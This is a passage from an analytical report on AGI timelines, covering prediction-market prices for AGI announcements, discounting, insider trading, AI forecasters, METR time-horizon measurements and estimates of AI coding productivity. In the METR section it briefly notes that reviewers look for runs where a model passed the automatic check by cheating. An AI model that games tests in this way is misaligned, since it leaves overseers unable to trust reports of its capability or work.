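| AI passes a high-quality Turing test | Manifold expected year | 2046 | May 2026 |
| AI beats top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | LEAP median | 2050 | April to May 2026 |
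| Superhuman AI | Sentinel's estimate | About 2028 | November 2026 |

The dates range from 2027 to 2050, and much of the spread comes from differing definitions. The forecasters' track records on AI also differ. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, who have been very accurate on shorter-term questions, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

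Prices for several dates imply a chance for each year. If prices give OpenAI a 15% chance of announcing AGI before 2027 and a 26% chance before 2028, the chance of an announcement in 2027, given none earlier, is 11/85, or 13%. The prices also imply 13% a year for 2028 and 2029. A trader with no idea when the announcement would come might well choose a constant rate like this.

The prices for any company are odder. They imply a chance of about 34% a year until the end of 2028, then 19% in 2029 and 7% in 2030. Traders may expect companies to lose interest in the term AGI, but it is at least as likely that few people trade the later contracts and nobody has corrected their prices.

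Long-range medians also move quickly. In early 2020 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 2050. The Decoder later reported it as October 2042 and, in a report about a year later, as January 2026. That month passed without the question resolving. On 20 June 2026 the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028, and 36 days later it was 3 September 2027, almost ten months earlier.

The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved the other way, from April 2030 (as of February 2025) to November 2030 (as of July 2026). One possible reason is the robotics requirement, which faster progress in coding does little to meet.

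Manifold's forecast for the Turing test moved even further, from an expected year of 2036 in March 2026 to 2046 in May. The total amount bet was about 1.1 million mana on both dates, so fairly little trading moved the forecast by a decade. An expected year is an average, which a small chance of very late dates can pull well past the median. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general AI question had an expected year of 2036, six years later than the Metaculus median, but the two figures could be consistent with almost the same beliefs. If The Information took its "coin flip" from an expected year, Manifold's even-odds date was probably earlier than 2036.

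Contracts on release dates are easier to check. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) opened after OpenAI disclosed on 1 August that it was using its next major model internally. In mid-August, prices implied a 13% chance of release by the end of the month, 40% by 15 September and 78% by 30 September. Linear interpolation between the last two gives a median of 19 September, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The interval rules missed the same release by at least 262 days, but they started from August 2025 and did not use OpenAI's disclosure. The market's small error reflects how close the release was more than it reflects traders' skill.

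### A disputed announcement

Reports differ on whether OpenAI announced AGI when it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Three days later, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive thought the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. But Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), a news summary, reported that OpenAI said the model had crossed the AGI threshold.

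A company that is 80% of the way to AGI has not reached it, so the Kagi News version is probably wrong. Under Kalshi's rules for any company, the phrase "AGI era" should not count. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI leaves more room for argument because, according to Struct, a site that tracks such contracts, OpenAI's own statements are the main source but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. If enough outlets had repeated the Kagi News version, holders of Yes could have demanded payment.

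Kalshi and Polymarket settle such disputes differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi employee decides whether events meet the rules. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those on the losing side lose some of their UMA to the winning side. Voters therefore gain by predicting how others will vote, which usually leads them to the correct answer.

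Careful rules don't prevent every dispute. Traders have disputed what counts as a suit and what counts as an invasion, and AGI is harder to define than either. They bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and argued for months about whether a particular jacket was one. The voters who settled the market chose No, although news outlets had called it a suit. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket decided that this was not an invasion, because its rules required an attempt to control territory.

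The price of an announcement contract therefore depends on both the chance that a company makes a statement and the chance that the judges accept it. If traders see a 40% chance that OpenAI will make some grand claim about AGI, and think the judges would accept half of such claims, the contract should trade at about 20 cents, whatever the traders believe about the technology.

### Waiting for the money

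Money tied up in a long contract could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, $1 due in ten years is worth 1/1.04^10, or about 68 cents, today. A trader who thinks the event is 50% likely should therefore pay at most half that, about 34 cents, for Yes.

The same trader would also pay at most 34 cents for No. Since Yes and No together cost about $1, she would buy No only when Yes cost 66 cents or more, and she has no reason to trade when Yes costs between 34 and 66 cents. So the market price won't necessarily be 34 cents. If all traders agreed with her, none would have a reason to move a price within that range, and a reader could mistake that price for a forecast.

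The table gives this range for a venue that pays no interest:

| Traders' true belief | One-year contract | Four-year contract | Ten-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10–13 cents | 9–23 cents | 7–39 cents |
| 50% | 48–52 cents | 43–57 cents | 34–66 cents |
| 90% | 87–90 cents | 77–91 cents | 61–93 cents |

Long-term contracts can easily make unlikely events look too likely. If everyone thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, Yes could still trade at 35 cents because no one would gain by correcting the price. No would cost 65 cents but be worth only 61 cents today, since buyers would have to wait ten years for the payout.

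Paying interest on open positions removes most of the problem. In 2024, Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash, initially at about 4% a year. Polymarket introduced a 4% yearly reward in 2025, but only for selected long-dated contracts. If the venue pays as much as the trader could earn elsewhere, waiting costs nothing and the even-chance contract is worth 50 cents again. If it pays one percentage point less, the contract is worth about 45 cents and the range is 45 to 55. Both companies can change their rates, so traders can't count on a given rate for a full decade.

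Kalshi's AGI contracts run for about four years at most and earn interest, so discounting should barely affect them. Manifold pays no real interest, and a trader who puts mana into a question about 2046 can't use it on questions that settle next week. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, so discounting doesn't affect their forecasts.

Market prices can understate the probability of an event that might make winnings useless, such as AI causing a catastrophe or making everyone so rich that another dollar hardly matters. Suppose traders think an event is 60% likely and expect money to be useless in a quarter of the cases where it happens. A Yes bet then has a 45% chance of a useful payout, and a No bet has a 40% chance. The two bets are equally attractive at a Yes price of 45/85, or about 53 cents, which is seven points below the traders' 60% estimate.

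The bias can also go the other way. A programmer who expects to lose her job to AI may buy Yes as insurance and pay more than her own estimate justifies. Both effects could matter for a contract on the automation of most work, but neither should matter much for a contract on a company's announcement, because money will almost certainly still be useful afterward.

### Few traders, and some who know too much

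Polymarket's market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2026 was small. Struct counted 504 traders, $78,000 of bets and about $9,100 of liquidity (money available to trade against). By comparison, The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model release reached nearly $10 million in one week of December 2025.

Experts have little reason to correct the price in a small market. Suppose the price is 15 cents and an expert is sure the true chance is 5%. She can buy No for 85 cents and expect 95 back, a gain of about 12%. Even if she bought every No share available at that price, she would expect to make less than $1,100. That would hardly pay for a week's research, so the error could last for months.

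Prices can differ between larger markets too. In early June 2026, Kalshi gave OpenAI a 59% chance of selling shares to the public by the end of September and Polymarket gave it 39%, according to the data site Dune. Different settlement rules may explain part of the gap. When another company went public, Dune reports, the announcement largely settled Kalshi's question, while Polymarket's stayed open until the shares began trading.

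Traders with inside knowledge may not be allowed to use it. Kalshi's rules for its AGI contracts on any company bar people with material non-public information from trading. Some people seem to trade on such information anyway. Rocket Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Their timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that they had inside information.

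Another Polymarket account got 22 of 23 questions about Google's most-searched people right and made $1 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, the trader was almost certainly a Google insider, though nobody has identified them. The Information reported that OpenAI fired an employee over prediction-market trades.

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for readers, because it makes prices more accurate. That is right for a release a week away, but it matters much less for AGI in 2030, since no employee knows what the company's models will be able to do by then. Insiders can also change the outcome. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase once ended a call with investors by reading out words that traders had bet he would say. An insider could likewise announce AGI to win a bet, although for OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares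 to the public, any gain from betting would be trivial next to the announcement's effect on its valuation.

### How accurate markets have been

Calibration and the Brier score are two common measures of accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Astra was released after the end of August but by 15 September. The 40% price for release by 15 September therefore scored (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36, and the 13% price for release by the end of August scored 0.13², or about 0.02.

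A study in the magazine Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, covers Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. He excluded subjects he considered useless for decisions and sorted the rest by possible use. Of the 6,797 remaining markets, 5,703 had settled, and he measured their accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

About a quarter of the markets in the sample lasted at least 90 days, and among these, the ones with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and has not improved since. Too few questions overlapped to compare these venues with Manifold or Metaculus.

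The study includes no forecasts made years ahead, so it is weak evidence about AGI in 2030. A trader who is good at predicting next month's interest-rate decision may have no special skill at forecasting technology. The link between trading and accuracy is also a reason to doubt the AGI contracts, which run for a long time with little trading. Asterisk describes a failure of this kind in small markets on Covid-19. Traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a threshold in late December 2021. A week later the Omicron variant hit, and cases exceeded the threshold.

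The study is harsher about AI markets, which its author thinks are too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy. There were a few dozen, with $25 million of bets, mostly about which company would have the best model on a given date. Kalshi settles some of these using Arena, a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. The author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in finding fault with markets.

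### AI forecasters

In 2026 AI systems became roughly as good as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes these systems as ordinary language models with added software that takes them through a long research process. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the forecasts can't be checked against the outcome until 2040.

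Contests give a better comparison of AI and human forecasters. Extrapolating from Metaculus results, Astral Codex Ten put the best AI forecasters at about 31 points on the site's scale in July 2026, compared with 36 for its top professionals. The AIs were gaining 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would close the gap around the end of 2026. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Partway through the summer contest, the same system was 40th, so luck plays a large part.

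The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. If they are right, AI scores should level off soon after they reach human scores.

Cheap AI forecasters could correct prices in some thin markets even if they don't improve further. An expert won't spend a week to make $1,100, but an AI could do the research for a few dollars. Preseen's founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months by finding many small mispricings, and that most of the easy money was now gone. Asterisk's sample ends in March 2026, so prices on short questions may now be more accurate than the study found.

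Questions that take years to settle will probably benefit less. Discounting affects AI traders as well as human ones, and better forecasting can't make a vague resolution rule precise. AI forecasters have also proved themselves mostly on questions that settle within months. FutureSearch gave a 1% chance, and Preseen 2.2%, to a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Astral Codex Ten didn't accept these estimates. Its writer's movement is campaigning for such a treaty, which gives him an obvious motive to reject them, but he is right that nobody has tested the systems on events of this kind.

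### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who has studied model releases may count the same evidence twice if she also updates on a market price. Suppose she starts with a 25% chance of automated coding by some date, or odds of 1 to 3. After seeing a chart of recent releases, she doubles the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%. She then finds a market at 40%. If the traders relied on the same chart, their price gives her no reason to change her estimate. If she treats the price as new evidence and doubles the odds again, she reaches 4 to 3, or 57%.

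Having many forecasters helps less if they make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI had about 1,800 forecasters in July 2026. They are equivalent to about two independent forecasters if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is only 0.1. Nobody has measured the correlation for such a question, but it is unlikely to be near zero among forecasters who follow the same releases and read the same commentary.

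The venues also copy one another. Manifold has a version of the Metaculus general AI question with the same rules, and the description of its Turing-test market quotes a Metaculus forecast. AI forecasters could increase this overlap, because hundreds of agents built on a few language models will tend to find the same pages and make the same errors.

Whether prices move before or after public news can help show if they contain independent information. The accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 did so before the news, so the price probably reflected something outsiders didn't know, but only about a date a few days away. The Metaculus median jumped between June and July 2026, in the weeks after Claude Fable 5 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That timing is consistent with forecasters reacting to releases, but a single jump can't establish that they were.

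The expected year in Manifold's Turing-test market moved from 2036 to 2046 in the two months around the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, even though that model was well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Traders may have had a good reason, but noise is a better explanation because the market has so little trading.

Prices can still be useful when traders and the forecaster have the same evidence, because traders may interpret it differently. If a forecaster estimates a 90% probability from a chart of model releases, while traders put it at 40%, she should find out whether they are answering a harder question, allowing for delays she has ignored, or not paying attention. Only the first two would be reasons to change her forecast or restate the event.

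## How much software work AI does today

Any forecast of when AI will automate coding starts from how much of the work AI already does, and in late 2026 that depends heavily on the measure used. The best models succeed about half the time on self-contained test problems that take a skilled person a working week. When OpenAI's researchers give their agents tasks of two to four hours, the agents succeed slightly less than half the time. Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much code as they did before 2025, but this doesn't mean they get eight times as much done.

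### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which tested 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025. The seven-month doubling time comes from this paper.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the details of the procedure. The people METR times have about five years' experience, and it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed the automatic check by cheating. The formula for the fitted curve is

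chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

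The horizon has grown faster since 2024. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and estimated from it that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 109 days.

| Model | Public release or announcement | 50% time horizon |
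|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from The Information's account of METR's November results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that account and also gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 17.5-fold in the 392 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. It therefore doubled every 95 days on average, though METR changed its tasks during that period.

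### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026, when it added the early version of Mythos Preview. Few of those tasks were long enough to show where such a model starts to fail. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, the results set a lower limit on its time horizon but hardly any upper limit.

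METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom (3.6 doublings), a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Cotra also says that METR often had to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks.

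Longer tasks are expensive to add. If METR paid three people to attempt each of 20 new week-long tasks, that would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than one person does in a year, and some attempts would fail. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the new tasks would also soon be too easy to measure progress.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is METR's latest attempt at a remedy. It adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as open-ended tasks with no automatic check, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

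Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Progress on such work is difficult to express as a time horizon because people have to judge each answer, and they often disagree. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. This matters less for forecasting the Automated Coder than for forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would have to decide what is worth testing.

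### How far to trust the curve

The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

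METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. If most people fail a task and one expert finishes it in three hours, METR records three hours, although a typical professional would need longer. Taking the failures into account raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Equal proportional increases in the horizon don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes early growth in the horizon look more impressive than it was, but every model in the table above was already past this easier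 range.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the shape of the fitted curve, because each extra task a model solves multiplies its time horizon. It adds that developers are trying to improve their models on this kind of task. The argument explains why steady gains would look exponential on METR's chart, but not why the gains came faster after 2024 or why there were any gains at all. If new models solved no more tasks than old ones, the same curve would show a flat line.

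Training aimed at such tasks is a better reason for caution, because the horizon could then grow faster than ability at ordinary work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. This gives some reassurance about the growth rate, but much less about the level.

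Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than a real job. METR (2026) notes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves talking with a person during the work. A week-long time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a normal week of an engineer's work on its own.

### What OpenAI's agents finish at work

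OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured success on the tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. It estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. These tasks were real work, with the vague instructions and awkward software that METR's tasks leave out.

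The average hides very large differences between tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at complex inference coding, which means writing software that runs finished models for users. An agent watching a training run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong, while inference code has to be correct, very fast and able to fit into a large existing system.

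The main bias is in the choice of tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that the figure covers only tasks that researchers delegated. They presumably don't delegate many of the jobs they expect an agent to fail, so the success rate on all two-to-four-hour work is probably lower than 46%. But people delegate harder jobs as models improve, which would hide some of the progress since March.

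The average success rate can also change just because the mix of tasks does. Suppose researchers delegated only run monitoring and inference coding, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 36% to 57%. That is nearly as large as the actual increase between March and October, so a forecaster needs figures for each kind of task to tell how much of the increase came from better AI.

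If the mix stayed about the same, the improvement was as fast as on METR's tasks. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85. On a curve with k = 0.86, that corresponds to a 3.4-fold increase in the horizon over seven months, or one doubling every four months.

OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A few used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. These amounts show that the agents are doing a lot of work, but they include failed attempts.

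### Naam's critique of benchmark horizons

The dispute over the difference between the two measurements began in November 2026. Naam argues that charts such as METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do in a real workplace. He compares predicted and real 80% horizons for models of similar ability, and gets ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

He also compares the companies' figures with the best model from any developer on 1 September, for which he predicts an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are less fair to the benchmarks than the ratios of 33 and 41, because they partly reflect comparing a stronger model with weaker ones.

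Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may not be the right measure to start from. He converts index scores to horizons using the past relationship between the two, and METR's measurements are least reliable for the longest horizons.

A comparison at 50% success does not use the index. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon at work is probably between two and three hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, which is 13 to 20 times as long. The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt the exact ratios, but the gap is still large without the index.

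Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, which would make data from OpenAI and Google weak evidence about the frontier. Public scores give this limited support, since GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points of Anthropic's record on the ECI, too close to suggest a thirtyfold difference in practical ability. Anthropic could have a much larger lead in unreleased models, but it has not published comparable data on its internal tasks. Naam criticises it for this and for removing so much of the evidence from METR's assessment.

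One objection is that some tasks at work are impossible. An agent may fail because it lacks access to a file, because the instructions contradict each other, or because nobody could have made the idea work. METR removes such tasks from its tests when it finds them, but a company's records will include many.

Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the measured 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a true 50% horizon of ten hours and a true 80% horizon of two hours, and that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks of a given length, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which on the same curve it does only for tasks of up to 24 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of the true one, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third. If a fifth or more of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no measured 80% horizon,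 because it could not reach 80% success at any task length.

Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of a thirtyfold gap at 80% success, but much less of the gap at 50%. A person given a contradictory instruction will often ask a colleague what it means, and an agent that cannot do this is less useful to an employer than you would expect from its benchmark score.

Differences in the human times probably explain some of the remaining gap. METR times professionals who come to each task as outsiders, and it thinks they take longer than people who do equivalent work every day. If an OpenAI researcher needed a third of an outsider's time, a three-hour job at OpenAI would count as a nine-hour task at METR, and the gap at 50% would shrink to a factor of four to seven. The one-third is only an illustration, since nobody has published a comparison for these tasks.

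METR has found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept.

Naam is right that a week-long benchmark horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a week of unsupervised work in an office, and METR gives the same warning. His claim that the gap is growing is less certain. He bases it on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew slowly from June to October, but success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. These trends can both be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while still making occasional mistakes on short ones. That would be a serious weakness for the Automated Coder, because a company without engineers would have nobody to catch those mistakes.

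### Eight times as much code

Counting code is a way to measure software work without test tasks. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged 2.5 times as much code a day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021 to 2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second. Merging code means adding it to the company's shared software, usually after review.

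Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more research this represents. He assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as planning and discussing results, and combines them with a Cobb-Douglas formula:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, which is about the median guess of people he has asked. He also assumes AI doesn't help with their other work. An eightfold increase in code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

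The formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, but Kwa shows that the answer hardly depends on it. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would spend less of their time coding, perhaps 17% instead of 50%, so AI would have to make them 23 times as fast at coding to produce eight times the code. They would put the time saved into other work, and their output would rise 2.75-fold.

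If extra code is instead a very good substitute, researchers might spend 95% of their time on coding. A coding uplift of 4.2 would then be enough to produce eight times the code, and research output would rise 3.1-fold. Research output is similar in the two cases even though the coding uplift is very different. This is partly luck, because an eightfold rise in code output is close to the 7.4-fold rise at which the result is least sensitive.

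The other assumptions matter more. Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary β, and the table does so using his simple formula. The last column assumes that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code as a person for the same result.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Research output if all lines count equally | Research output after allowing for longer code |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
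| 40% | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 70% | 4.3 times | 2.8 times |

The figure of 1.83 is Kwa's rough estimate from ten developers who worked both with and without AI in early 2025, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. He doubts that longer code explains most of the eightfold rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models do not seem much wordier than their predecessors.

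Extra code can also be nearly worthless. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check, neither of which anyone would have written by hand. If half of Anthropic's merged lines were like this and contributed nothing, useful code output would have risen only fourfold, and research output would have doubled.

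AI probably also helps most with the least important code. When Kwa allows for this, his estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Researchers may also write more code than is good for their work because using agents is fun. But if AI made the other half of the job just 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The estimate is for researchers' productivity, not the overall pace of AI progress, so it is consistent with the doubled pace in Mowshowitz's summary of METR's later assessment but does not confirm it.

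### Developer trials and surveys

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much AI speeds people up. In the best-known one, run in early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers took about 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is now out of date. The developers used models from before GPT-5, many were new to working with AI, and they knew their own projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Their misjudgment of their own speed is still useful evidence. Immediately after doing the work, they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4.

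METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, as its February progress report mentions (METR (2026)), but by then many developers were unwilling to work without AI. According to Kwa, this made a proper trial impossible. The developers who refuse are likely those AI helps most, so a trial of the rest would probably underestimate the benefit. The refusals are evidence that developers value AI, but they don't measure how much it speeds up their work.

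METR has also explored using records of agents' sessions to estimate how much time the agents save. This avoids asking people to give up their tools, but it can overestimate the benefit when agents do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would take an engineer five hours. That would count as a thirtyfold speed-up, but if the engineer would have spent at most 20 minutes to have the dashboard, the benefit is worth about ten minutes.

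Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a METR survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers, respondents said AI made them about twice as productive on average. At Anthropic, the median answer in March 2026 was four times as productive. Part of the difference may be real, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview internally since February.

If people still exaggerate as much as the developers did in 2025, the reported twofold gain falls to 1.4 and the fourfold gain to 2.8. The 2.8 happens to match Kwa's first calculation, but Greenblatt estimated only about 1.6 for the same period at Anthropic. Nobody has measured how much people exaggerate with current tools. Agents now work for long stretches while the engineer does something else, which may make it even harder to judge how long a job would have taken without them.

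## Extrapolating to the date when coding is automated

To predict when AI will automate coding by extrapolating a measure of AI progress, a forecaster needs the measure's current value, its growth rate, and the value it will have when coding is automated. Forecasters have to guess that last value because no company has automated its coding yet. The AI Futures Project guesses it for three measures: the time horizon, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' coding work), and the leading AI company's revenue.

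### Three measures and their targets

The group's original method extrapolates the time horizon until it seems long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed.

The table shows how much this matters. It starts from GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, and uses the latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

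| 80% horizon needed | If every doubling takes 3.6 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | December 2027 | October 2027 |
| One working year | January 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three working years | July 2029 | July 2028 |
| 100 working years | January 2031 | January 2029 |

The targets differ by a factor of 1,200, but the dates differ by at most three years. The last column uses a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project prefers such a curve because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. In December 2025, switching to steady doubling moved Kokotajlo's model date from 2029 to 2034.

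The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On AI companies' internal tasks, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's, a much smaller gap than OpenAI's figures imply. The horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked tasks than on internal ones, a difference of about 20 months of growth.

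In the revenue method, a forecaster guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when AI automates its coding, converts that figure into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates when a model will reach that score. The conversion uses the past trend, in which the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year in August 2026. If coding is automated when annual revenue reaches $500 billion, the ECI has to rise another 13 points, which would take 11 months at 15 points a year. If it is automated at $5 trillion, the ECI has to rise 28 points, which would take almost two years. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold, which would lengthen both estimates.

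Revenue can change for reasons unrelated to capability, such as changes in profit margins or in the share of chips that serve customers. Combining companies' revenue can also distort the trend. Todd finds that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose partly because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the total.

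A cruder version of the method extrapolates AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, which is a much larger change than automated coding. An extrapolation made in December 2025 started from $20 billion a year, assumed 4.1-fold annual growth, and reached $100 trillion a year at the end of 2031.

Lifland and colleagues' favourite measure is coding uplift, whose target they consider much less uncertain than the time horizon's. They use a target of 20 in a simple version of the method, while their full model gives 32 in the median case. However, nobody has measured current uplift well.

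### Working the uplift formula

An AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so the simple version tracks the gain, which is uplift minus 1, and assumes that it doubles at a constant rate:

months to automation = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

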